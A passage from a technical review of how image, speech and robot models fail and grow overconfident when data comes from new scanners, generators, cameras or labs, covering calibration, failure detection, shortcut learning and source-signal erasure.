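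As in the screening example, a low ECE (0.022) occurred alongside high confidence in wrong answers (83%). Only 5.9% of the MIMIC-CXR images showed a collapsed lung, so a model can have a low ECE because it is right about nearly all the other images, yet still be confident when it misses a collapsed lung. DenseNet-121 gave a collapsed lung a probability of at least 90% in only eight images that didn't show one, and ResNet-50 did so in only four, so most of the highly confident errors were presumably missed cases.

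### What improves calibration on new sources

In a broader comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested whether other methods do better. They trained 420 models for eight tasks. In one task, which comes close to isolating the effect of the device, they trained models to grade breast density on images from one type of mammography machine and tested them on images from five others, plus synthetic images from the first machine, all from the EMBED collection. The other tasks included retinal photographs, tissue slides with different staining, and the move from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR.

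For a single model, the most reliable method was to add unrelated pictures to the data used for fitting the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary calibration images, and gave each a label divided equally among all the classes. This improved calibration on shifted data even for mammograms and X-rays, which look nothing like the textures. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, $T$, so the textures can help only by making the model less confident about everything. The fitting process penalizes confident answers on the textures, which raises the best $T$. This helps if the model would otherwise be overconfident at the next hospital, but it can make the model underconfident on data from its original source. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off in several of the tasks.

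Changes to the training loss had a similar effect. *Label smoothing* lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to a slightly smaller value, 97.5% for two classes at the strength used here. *Entropy regularisation* rewards the model for spreading its probabilities. Together they gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks without a correction afterwards. With a correction, the choice of training loss made no consistent difference.

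Starting from a foundation model instead of training from scratch also improved calibration, both on data from the training source and on new data. So did using *ensembles*, which average the predictions of several models. Ensembles worked best on shifted data when the team fitted each member's temperature before averaging, but adding textures to that method often made calibration worse. Foundation models can still be badly overconfident, as the blood-cell results show.

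A method that adjusts the temperature for each image, based on how far its features are from those of known images, had mixed results overall. It gave substantial gains on the mammography task, where the main change was the device, but one such task is not enough to show that the method works for device changes in general.

A developer can't safely choose among these methods by testing them only on familiar data. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods by ECE on familiar data and again on shifted data, for eight models that process images and text. For most of the models tested on retinal photographs, the two rankings were unrelated or tended to be opposite.

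### Detecting silent failures

Even when a model is well calibrated, a hospital can't tell which of its answers are wrong. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) define a *silent failure* as a wrong prediction with a high confidence score, so that nobody has a reason to check it. They compared nine scores for deciding which cases to refer to a person, with plain softmax confidence as the baseline.

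The measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve. It averages the error rate on all cases with the error rates on those that remain as the least confident cases are removed one by one. Suppose a model gets one of four cases wrong, an accuracy of 75%. If it is least confident in that case, the error rates are 25%, 0%, 0% and 0%, which average about 6%. If it is most confident in that case, they are 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%, which average 52%.

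The table gives the averages for three of the scores, on familiar data and after an acquisition shift. Lower scores are better. For X-rays and skin images, the researchers held out whole collections or hospitals, and for cell microscopy they held out experimental batches.

| Score | X-rays, familiar | X-rays, shifted | Skin, familiar | Skin, shifted | Cells, familiar | Cells, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
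| Softmax confidence | 15.3 | 23.1 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 13.3 | 32.4 |
| Averaged softmax confidence | 14.9 | 22.1 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 12.6 | 31.8 |
| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 22.8 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 21.9 | 61.9 |

The second score averages the softmax over several runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. ConfidNet is an add-on trained to predict whether the classifier is right. No score reliably beat plain softmax confidence across all the shifts, although averaging brought small gains. One score was the best of all on unfamiliar skin images from one hospital but poor on those from another.

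These figures also rise when a model makes more mistakes of any kind, so their rise after a shift doesn't prove that confidence became less informative. The rise still means that referring uncertain cases to a doctor misses more errors at a new source. Not every change of source causes a large rise. In the skin results, the figure stayed below 1% after a change of hospital, but reached 49% when the researchers tested on types of lesion absent from training.

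Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain that softmax confidence misses some errors because it is a single number computed from many features, which can change a lot in some directions without affecting it. Their detector also measures how typical an image's features are of the predicted class in those directions. It matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons on ordinary photographs, but the tests didn't include images from medical scanners. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that earlier careful evaluations rarely found elaborate scores better than simple ones.

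Another approach uses detectors that flag unfamiliar images rather than wrong answers. According to *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025), these detectors handle large shifts but struggle with subtle ones, including differences in how the images were acquired. The paper proposes altering each X-ray slightly and flagging those whose predictions change most. Some of the X-rays flagged this way had passed as safe under ordinary confidence scores.

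*Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) applies a related idea to brain tumours by simulating changes in how the MRI scan was made. In an earlier benchmark, disagreement between separately trained networks was the most reliable warning of failure, but using several networks takes more computation. For a single network, the best warning combined its sensitivity to the simulated changes with its ordinary uncertainty. Training the network to ignore the changes weakened this warning and didn't improve its tumour outlines, so making a model's answers more stable may make its errors harder to detect.

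Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, found with prostate and hippocampus MRI that published scores for detecting segmentation failures can be too favourable when they pool several hospitals. As in Zech and colleagues' pooled pneumonia test, a detector can score well just by recognising the hospital where failures are more common, even if it misses the failures within each hospital.

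### Tumours outlined where there are none

Models that outline tumours can also make confident errors. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, trained a network to outline lung tumours on 317 CT scans. They then gave it 1,916 scans of other kinds: chest scans of patients with blood clots in the lungs or suspected COVID-19, and abdominal scans of patients with kidney cancer or a healthy pancreas. The network wrongly outlined at least one tumour on almost 90% of them, and the researchers observed that it was typically confident in these outlines.

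The network was trained only on scans with lung tumours, so it had no examples of the correct response to a scan without one. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan extracted the network's internal features around each predicted tumour, including the false ones, and used them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to separate lung-cancer scans from the others. It reached an AUC above 0.935 for the other chest scans and above 0.99 for the abdominal ones. As few as 20 examples of unsuitable scans were enough for strong performance.

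These figures don't show that a hospital could detect errors caused by a new scanner just as well. The unsuitable scans differed from the training scans in disease or body region, and the designers chose features that tolerate ordinary differences in imaging. Detecting errors on unsuitable scans is also easier in principle, because any tumour outline on a scan without a lung tumour is wrong, so the detector only has to recognise the kind of scan. A new scanner affects every scan, including those the network gets right, so flagging all of them wouldn't help to find the errors.

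### When errors are confident

The evidence suggests that errors are most confident when a new source shifts a measurement that the classifier uses, making one class look like another. The clearest case is the lymphocytes that DinoBloom's probe classified as neutrophils. When a new source only weakens the useful signal, as blur does, the model is more likely to be less confident, provided the classes were about equally common in training. For a rare disease, losing the signal is enough to cause confident errors, nearly all of them in patients who have the disease but are classified as not having it. The ECE can stay low even then.

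A developer could test this by comparing a noisier scanner with a blurrier one on the same objects. If the explanation is right, the noisier scanner should cause more confident errors wherever noise resembles a sign of disease, and the blurrier one should move the predicted probabilities towards the class proportions in the training data. None of the medical studies above separated these effects. A hospital that installs a model therefore can't tell from the type of scanner alone how confident the model's errors will be, and has to measure their confidence on labelled local cases that include enough patients with the disease.

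## Evidence from outside medicine

Noyan's eight-pixel test on leaf photographs showed that, outside medicine too, a source can reveal the label. Researchers in four other fields have found similar problems, and the relationship between source and label differs by field.

| Field | Source of the training data | Background regularity | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting generated images | One generator makes all the fakes | Fine pixel patterns left by that generator | Source-label confounding |
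| Detecting synthetic speech | People record the genuine clips, software makes the fakes | Silence at the start and end | Source-label confounding |
| Identifying wild animals | A few fixed cameras | Scenery, light and viewing angle | Constant at each camera, partly confounded across cameras |
| Controlling robots | Separate laboratories | Camera position and surroundings | Constant within a laboratory, confounded across laboratories |

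### Detectors of generated images

A detector of generated images classifies each picture as coming from a camera or a generator, so the label identifies the source. The traces a generator leaves are good evidence that an image is fake, but a detector trained on one generator can treat the absence of that generator's traces as evidence that an image is real.

Early results on detecting generated images were encouraging. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a detector on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. The team then tested the detector on ten other generators and measured average precision, a ranking score on which guessing gets about 50% here. The detector scored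 98.5% on StyleGAN, 96.8% on CycleGAN and 88.2% on BigGAN. A version trained with lighter augmentation scored 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which came out after the original experiments.

These scores depended on how Wang and colleagues prepared the training images. Without random blurring and JPEG compression during training, the score on BigGAN was only 72.2%. The variety of subjects mattered more than the number of images. A detector trained on two kinds of object averaged 81.3% over all eleven generators, while a detector trained on 16 kinds averaged 91.4%. Cutting the number of images to a tenth while keeping all 20 kinds lowered the average only from 90.8% to 87.8%.

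Most of these generators had a similar structure, but the next generation, diffusion models, worked differently, producing an image by removing noise step by step. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) ran Wang and colleagues' detector on two diffusion models and an open version of DALL-E, and counted its errors on photographs and fakes separately.

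| Generator | Photographs called real | Generated images called fake |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN (a GAN) | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN (a GAN) | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E | 99.6% | 4.9% |

The detector's overall accuracy on the last three is close to 50% because it called nearly everything real, not because it was guessing. Ojha and colleagues describe "real" as a sink class, which collects every image that lacks the GAN's traces.

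This is the clearest example of a *learned default*, the answer that a model gives when it finds none of the cues it learned. Let $t$ be the strength of the ProGAN trace, equal to 1 in ProGAN's images and 0 in photographs. A detector could separate the two with

$$\text{logit(fake)} = 8t-4,$$

which gives a ProGAN image a 98% probability of being fake and a photograph a 2% probability. An image from a diffusion model has other traces, but its $t$ is also about 0. The detector therefore puts the probability that it is fake at 2%, and is 98% confident of the wrong answer.

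The default here comes from the photographs in the training set. They had no trace, so training moved the offset to −4 to classify them correctly. This default differs from the constant guess that Kang and colleagues described, which would be 50% because half of the training images were fake. A new kind of fake also has no trace, so the detector treats it as a photograph rather than as something unfamiliar. The numbers in this example are invented, and Ojha and colleagues reported accuracy and average precision rather than probabilities, so their results don't show how confident the wrong answers were.

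The nature of the trace is less certain. Ojha and colleagues compared the average frequency content of images from several generators and found a repeated pattern in the output of two GANs that was missing from diffusion images and photographs. They suggested that the detector detects this pattern. But Wang and colleagues had found relatively few such artefacts in ProGAN's images, so the detector may have learned something else that GANs share.

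Moving the threshold helps mainly within the GAN family. When Ojha and colleagues chose the best threshold for each test set, accuracy rose from 69% to 93% on StyleGAN but from 51% to 63% on latent diffusion. The detector had lost most of its ranking on latent diffusion, whereas the toy model kept a perfect ranking on its new scanner.

A further comparison points to training, rather than the network's design, as the cause. Ojha and colleagues trained all of CLIP's image network on the ProGAN data, and it scored 50.7% on latent diffusion. When they instead froze the network and trained only a linear probe on its features, with the same data, the probe scored 94.2%. CLIP's features evidently contained information that separates diffusion images from photographs, and training the whole network on one generator made it discard or stop using that information. The probe did less well on guided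 diffusion (70.0%), so frozen features don't solve the problem completely.

### Newer generators

Detectors have improved a great deal since then, but they still do worse on generators that differ from those they were trained on. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested several detectors on images from 33 generators. B-Free, an existing detector, was 98.9% accurate on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model from 2022, but 72.1% accurate on GPT-Image-2 and 60.2% on GPT-Image-1.5. On the same three generators, the best new detector in the comparison, FOX, fell from 99.7% to 76.3% and 72.9%.

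A detector's results also depend heavily on which collection of images it is tested on. In *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a detector called Effort caught 97% of the generated images in one benchmark and 15% in another. The best of the nine detectors averaged 90% and never fell below 76%, so failures this severe aren't inevitable. These figures cover only generated images, so a detector that called every image fake would score 100%.

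A detector can also mistake real photographs for fakes. *SSAFE* (2026) compares detectors trained on different collections, testing them on recent smartphone photographs, pictures from photo-sharing sites and the output of 28 newer generators. The detector trained on OpenFake, which has images from 35 generators, caught every image from GPT-Image-1 but accepted only 29.7% of the real photographs. It flagged the other 70.3% as fake, almost the same share as for images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 (70.4%), so its verdict could not distinguish those two sources. Training on a hand-picked set of 10,000 images, with fakes from only eight generators, raised the share of photographs accepted to 98.3% and still caught 94.2% of the GPT-Image-1 images. A detector trained on varied fakes can still fail if its training photographs don't resemble the ones people now take.

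Part of the remaining loss comes from the threshold. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) took the detector Effort, trained with fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 only, and adjusted its scores for each new generator. Average accuracy over eight generators rose from 91.4% to 96.6%, and accuracy on the hardest one rose from 78.8% to 96.6%. This correction must have moved the threshold, which temperature scaling does not do. Moving the threshold works only if the detector still ranks most fakes above most photographs. *REALIS* (2026) suggests that the ranking also gets worse on harder images. Its detectors' AUC, averaged over detectors and generators, was about 0.86 on the ordinary test set and about 0.75 on a set of "expert" generators. At the default threshold of 0.5, the detectors missed most of the images from several of those expert generators.

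Direct measurements of confidence are scarcer. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.006 on ordinary test images and 0.011 after re-encoding the real and generated images in the same way. Both figures are for generators that the detector had trained on, so they provide little evidence about its calibration on a new one. The paper also addresses a case of confounding by processing, in which the file format reveals the label. Because this trace carries over easily from one generator to the next, a detector that relies on it can pass a test on an unseen generator without having learned anything about generated images.

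### Detectors of synthetic speech

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for software that tells genuine speech from synthetic or converted speech. Its 2019 dataset became the standard for training and comparing detectors. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that the genuine clips had much longer silences at the start and end than many of the fakes. Text-to-speech systems usually produce no such silence, because engineers trim it from the training recordings.

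To test how well the opening silence alone could distinguish fake clips from genuine ones, the team trained a small network using only the length of that silence. They measured the *equal error rate* (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fake clips a detector accepts equals the share of genuine clips it rejects. The network reached an EER of 15.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

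They then trained three ordinary detectors on audio with and without the silence. The development set is for checks during training. The evaluation set is the real test and contains synthesis methods not found in the training data.

| Network | Development, silence kept | Development, silence trimmed | Evaluation, silence kept | Evaluation, silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 7.1% | 8.8% | 5.9% | 27.2% |
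| CNN | 0.2% | 0.7% | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 0.8% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 27.3% |

With the silence removed, all three networks did worse on the evaluation set than the network given only the length of the silence. The error rate of RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 challenge, rose from 3.6% to 15.5%.

On the development set, the networks given trimmed audio could still detect fakes, the CNN almost perfectly, so they had found other cues. Those cues evidently didn't carry over to the new synthesis methods, but the silence cue did, because most text-to-speech systems leave silence out. In this dataset the shortcut generalised better than the features the designers wanted the networks to learn, so networks that used it scored better even on unseen synthesis methods.

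In another run, Müller and colleagues trained an LSTM on intact clips and trimmed only the test clips. Its EER rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. Some of that rise may come from the abrupt start of a trimmed clip, which was absent from the training data. Training and testing on trimmed clips avoids this mismatch but still gave an EER of 27.3%, more than three times the original.

Silence can be a legitimate cue for detecting fake speech. A genuine recording contains faint room noise between words, and a synthesiser may not imitate it well. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that some synthesisers output zeros during silences, and trims the silence from two ASVspoof datasets so that detectors can't use this difference. The zeros would identify a fake from such a synthesiser in any dataset, but a forger could remove the cue by adding a little noise.

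According to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), the organisers of the 2021 challenge checked for the problem by including hidden test subsets with the non-speech parts removed, and the top-ranked systems did worse on them, especially on text-to-speech fakes.

Audio deepfake detectors make many more errors on recordings from other sources. *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) took detectors trained on ASVspoof and tested them on "in-the-wild" clips of celebrities and public figures. Their equal error rates (EERs) rose by about 200% to 1,000%, and many did no better than guessing. Training the best detector on every part of the ASVspoof 2019 dataset did not improve its EER, which was 33.1%. This is plausible because the additional data had more voices and synthesis methods but came from the same collection of recorded speakers as the rest, VCTK.

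Detectors may do worse on in-the-wild fakes because those fakes are better made, or because they differ from the fakes in training. *Harder or Different?* (2024) tried to separate these explanations and attributed the loss almost entirely to the difference from training. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) is more pessimistic. It found that a leading detector also got worse across recording conditions and years. It argues that no finite dataset can cover the growing range of conditions, and that better synthesis will make real and fake speech overlap. Even unlimited training data would not remove this overlap, though it could fill gaps in coverage.

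The EER does not measure confidence, because the evaluator sets its threshold on the test data. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) comes closer to measuring it. It trained a small detector only on patterns of silence and converted its output into a calibrated log-likelihood ratio, which is above zero when the evidence favours a fake. For one type of synthetic speech the score exceeded 2, which the paper calls very strong evidence. For some other types it was slightly below zero. The length of the pauses can thus produce a very confident score, which in this case was correct. The same detector could wrongly give an equally high score to a genuine clip that someone had trimmed before uploading.

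### Camera traps

Ecologists count animals with camera traps, which take pictures when something warm or moving passes. A camera stays in one place for months, so its background hardly changes. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained networks on pictures taken on even days at ten locations, then tested them on pictures taken on odd days at the same locations and on pictures from nine new ones.

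| Input | Error, known locations | Error, new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Animal cropped out of the picture | 8.1% | 19.6% |

All 20 locations were in one region with the same species, and the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so a change in prevalence probably doesn't explain the loss of accuracy at new locations. Cropping removed most of the scenery and more than halved the errors at both kinds of location, but the networks still made over twice as many errors at new locations as at known ones. A crop keeps the lighting, the angle and the type of flash, which differed between cameras. The error at known locations may also be too low, since the same bobcat could pass the same camera on consecutive days.

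At any one location the background is constant, and the network could learn it through feature contamination. But each location had its own mix of species, so in the pooled data from ten locations the background also predicted the animal. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of feature contamination from the effect of this correlation. Adding more pictures from the same locations helped little. Accuracy at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

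Detecting animals transferred to new locations better than identifying their species. The networks that drew boxes around animals scored about 77% at known locations and 71% at new ones, and the gap nearly closed when they could use several frames of the same event. Current practice takes advantage of this by separating the two tasks. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes how a general detector called MegaDetector first locates the animal and discards empty frames, and a regional model then identifies the species.

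Testing on new cameras has also become standard. One version of the iWildCam benchmark, described in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), covers 182 categories and has 129,809 training pictures from 243 cameras and a separate test set from 48 others. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that testing on new cameras isn't what most ecologists need, and instead studies how well a model works over time at a fixed site. That is a fair point for teams that keep their cameras in place, but even then the source isn't entirely constant, because vegetation and species change with the seasons. Beery and colleagues interleaved their training and test days for this reason.

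Accuracy at new locations now varies widely. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites one model trained in the United States that was 81.8% accurate on Canadian pictures of the same species, and another that was 90% accurate on pictures from 227 separate camera stations in Gabon.

The evidence on confidence is mixed, and a change of source doesn't always make a model overconfident on average. Beery and colleagues' network classified one bobcat as a cat with an average confidence of 82% and another as a raccoon with 84%, but these are single examples. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026), a model for African forests, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17 on videos meant to represent real use. It was underconfident: in most confidence groups, it was right more often than its probabilities implied.

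### Robot policies

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. No laboratory can record enough demonstrations alone, so researchers pool them. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, holds over a million demonstrations from many separately collected datasets. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that pooling creates a shortcut. Each laboratory has its own room, camera position and list of tasks. Within one laboratory, the camera position is little help in predicting the task, but across the pooled data it identifies the laboratory, which narrows down the possible tasks.

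In a simulator, the team told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge dataset. All three consistently went for a can of Coke instead, a task found only in another dataset, RT-1.

Xing and colleagues also worked out how strong the link can be. Let $u$ stand for whatever defines the task and $v$ for irrelevant features such as the viewpoint. If two laboratories contribute equally, share no tasks or viewpoints, and vary the two independently, then

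$$\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, $H$ is the entropy (a measure of variety, in bits), and $C$ adds up the entropies of $u$ and $v$ inside each laboratory. If each laboratory has one task and one viewpoint, $C=0$ and the ratio is 1. The scene then determines the task, and a policy can ignore the instruction. If each has four equally common tasks and four viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, $C=8$ and the ratio falls to 1/3. The scene still identifies the laboratory, but four tasks remain possible, so the policy needs the instruction to choose among them. A small ratio isn't complete protection, because the policy could still refuse to consider the other laboratory's tasks.

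The team tested this on a real arm with two cameras. They fine-tuned π0, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets, on one object filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials and often carried out the task it had learned from that viewpoint instead. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success on the swapped combinations rose to 75% and the policy stopped carrying out the wrong task. Because only the training data had changed, this is good evidence that the data caused the errors, although the experiment involved one arm and three objects.

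More variety didn't always help. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. A policy called MiniVLA then failed every time on new combinations of task and viewpoint, because the added viewpoints had made it easier to infer the task from the scene.

Xing and colleagues measured success and wrong-task behaviour, but not confidence. A policy outputs movements, so a person watching the robot would see it carry out the wrong task with no indication of uncertainty.

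Ordinary benchmarks can miss this problem. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy without any instructions and tested it on 24 simulated household tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same policy trained with instructions. The test scenes resembled the training scenes so closely that the image alone was usually enough to identify the task. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) exposed the shortcut by recombining familiar instructions and scenes. In training, the word "red" had been paired with a downward movement. When the researchers put the red object at the top, the word could still trigger the downward movement.

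## What happens when sources are added or the source signal is removed

A successful fix points to the cause of a model's errors, but a failed one is harder to interpret. If researchers erase the traces of the source from a model's features and accuracy on new data stays low, either the errors have another cause or the erasure also destroyed useful information.

### Sixteen brain MRI datasets, tested on a seventeenth

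An MRI scanner can run several programmes, called sequences, which make different tissues look bright. Luu and Tuchinov tested whether features that predict the sequence in some datasets also predict it in others. They used sequence as the label because it was the only one available for every scan in their 17 public datasets, which cover brain tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke, epilepsy, neurodegenerative disease and healthy people. They trained linear probes on features from 4,167 scans, with at most about 300 from any one dataset, to identify which of four sequences produced each scan: T1, T1 with a contrast agent, T2 or FLAIR.

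Luu and Tuchinov compared eight kinds of frozen features. One kind consisted of 26 simple statistics, such as brightness percentiles and voxel size. The other seven came from networks, one of which had random weights. For each kind, they trained a probe on 16 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each dataset in turn. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. Guessing would give 0.06 for the dataset and 0.25 for the sequence. The last column averages over the ten datasets that contain more than one sequence.

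| Features | Pretraining | Dataset identified | Sequence, same dataset | Sequence, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics | None | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Untrained network | None | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| MedicalNet | MRI and CT | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| SwinUNETR | CT | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| BrainIAC | Brain MRI | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| BrainFM | Brain MRI, artificially varied | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
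| 3DINO | MRI, CT and PET of many organs | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SAM-Med3D | CT and MRI of many organs | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

All eight kinds of features contained the information needed to recognise the sequence, but six of them lost 34 to 45 percentage points on a new dataset, even with a probe trained on 16 sources.

Features that made the dataset easier to identify didn't transfer worse. 3DINO's features were the best both for identifying the dataset and for recognising the sequence in a new dataset. Features from a copy of 3DINO's network with random weights were the worst for identifying the dataset (0.79), but they scored only 0.50 for recognising the sequence in a new dataset.

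The source signal is already in the data before pretraining. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shrank brain scans to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels and predicted the site directly from the voxel values, with a score of 0.95 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An untrained network's features predicted the site as well as a pretrained network's did, and adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis hardly lowered the scores. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) found that a pretrained network's features for functional MRI clustered by acquisition batch, even within one site, and kept less information about diagnosis than simpler measures of connectivity did.

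### A shift or a change of direction

A linear probe can fail on a new dataset even when the classes there are well separated. Suppose each scan has two features, and in the training data T1 scans lie at (−1, 0) and T2 scans at (1, 0). The probe learns to use only the sign of the first feature.

- If T1 scans in a new dataset lie at (2, 0) and T2 scans at (4, 0), the probe classifies both as T2. Subtracting the dataset's average, (3, 0), repairs this.
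- If they lie at (0, −1) and (0, 1), the first feature is zero for both, so the probe has to guess. The average is already (0, 0), and subtracting it changes nothing.

Luu and Tuchinov tried subtracting each dataset's average, which they call centring. They also tried a version that uses the labels to give every sequence equal weight in the average. Neither version significantly changed accuracy on new datasets for any kind of features. They then measured whether the datasets separate the sequences along the same directions. Let $\mu_{d,m}$ be the average feature vector of sequence $m$ in dataset $d$, and $c_d$ the average of these vectors over the sequences in that dataset. The offset $o_{d,m}=\mu_{d,m}-c_d$ describes how a sequence differs from the rest of its own dataset. For a new dataset $h$ with sequences $M_h$, the *direction consistency* is

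$$C(h)=\frac{1}{|M_h|}\sum_{m\in M_h}\cos\bigl(o_{h,m},\,\bar o_m\bigr),$$

where $\bar o_m$ is the average offset of sequence $m$ in the training datasets. In the example, $C$ is 1 for the displaced dataset and 0 for the rotated one.

The rank correlation between direction consistency and accuracy on the new dataset was 0.60. Some of this correlation is built in, because the consistency score uses the new dataset's labels. But a version computed from the training datasets alone still correlated with how well the different kinds of features transferred (0.69). Consistent directions weren't enough by themselves. BrainIAC's were as consistent as 3DINO's, but the differences between its sequences were small compared with the spread within each sequence.

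A hospital with unlabelled scans could group them by similarity and compare the groups' offsets with those in the training data. The resulting score had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with accuracy across datasets, compared with only 0.03 for the probe's average confidence. Confidence ranked the kinds of features much better (0.91), although it had failed to rank the encoders for blood cells.

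### Four ways to erase the source

Luu and Tuchinov then applied four standard methods for removing information about the dataset:

- INLP trains a linear classifier to identify the dataset, removes the directions that the classifier uses, and repeats.
- LEACE calculates the smallest change to the features that leaves no linear trace of the dataset.
- CORAL transforms each dataset's features so that their means and covariances match those of the training data.
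- Adversarial training fits a small network that changes the features until another network can't identify the dataset from them.

The next table gives sequence accuracy on new datasets before and after each method for four of the eight kinds of features.

| Features | Before | INLP | LEACE | CORAL | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| BrainFM | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
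| 3DINO | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

None of the 32 combinations of method and features produced a significant gain, and seven produced a significant loss. The methods removed the source signal to varying degrees. After LEACE, the accuracy of identifying the dataset from the networks' features fell from 0.84–0.95 to 0.03–0.26, but recognition of the sequence within the training datasets also fell, by 0.14 to 0.24. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.05.

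Luu and Tuchinov conclude that the features don't store the dataset and the sequence separately. If the directions that separate the sequences differ between datasets, they also help to identify the dataset, so erasing them to remove the dataset information also removes information about the sequence.

The make-up of the datasets could explain part of the loss more simply. Six of the 17 datasets contain only T1 scans and another contains only FLAIR, so the dataset partly predicts the sequence. To make a T1-only dataset indistinguishable from a mixed one, LEACE has to remove some of the difference between T1 and the other sequences, even if every dataset encodes the sequence along the same directions. Centring has a similar weakness, as it did for blood cells when one type dominated, and giving the sequences equal weight doesn't help when a dataset has only one. The centring test may therefore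 have missed a real shift. The consistency scores avoid this problem because Luu and Tuchinov calculated them only from datasets with several sequences.

Their test on sex avoids it too, because all ten datasets in that test include men and women. Accuracy on a new dataset was between 0.51 and 0.69, barely better than guessing for some features. This time centring raised the accuracy of the simple statistics from 0.51 to 0.61, and CORAL raised it to 0.65. Centring also gave MedicalNet and BrainFM small gains, but these weren't significant. LEACE never helped. Directions still differed between datasets, but part of the failure came from a shift that centring could undo.

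Erasing the source signal can also harm a model, depending on its task. Rahbar found that it did not harm a classifier that gives one label per scan but did damage a model that outlines brain structures. Outlining requires detailed anatomical information, and the directions that encode the site apparently also encode some of that information.

### Scanner shifts in pathology

The scanner seems to have a simpler effect on pathology features. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* examined PLISM, a dataset of sections from one block that holds 46 kinds of human tissue. Its makers stained the sections in 13 ways and digitised each on seven scanners. In a two-dimensional map of one foundation model's features, the points from each scanner formed a cloud. The clouds had similar shapes but different positions, as if each scanner had added a constant to the features. Sharma and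 Tapadiva also found that sources of blood cell images differed mainly in the average value of each feature.

If features from different scanners differed only by a constant, subtracting it would solve the problem. The paper argues that this wouldn't be enough, because fine-tuning changed the features deep inside the network. In a test of finding the same piece of tissue on another scanner, the fine-tuned network's features reached a given level of accuracy about eight layers earlier than the original's. At the last layer, the average precision was about 0.99 after fine-tuning and 0.91 before. These results show that changing the encoder works, but the paper reports no comparison with subtracting each scanner's average from the features, so it doesn't establish that subtraction fails. The map is also weak evidence for a simple shift, since it shows 225 pieces of one tissue in two dimensions.

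The fine-tuning itself gave good results for all ten foundation models. The main measure was PathoROB's version of the robustness index,

$$\text{RI}=\frac{SO}{SO+OS},$$

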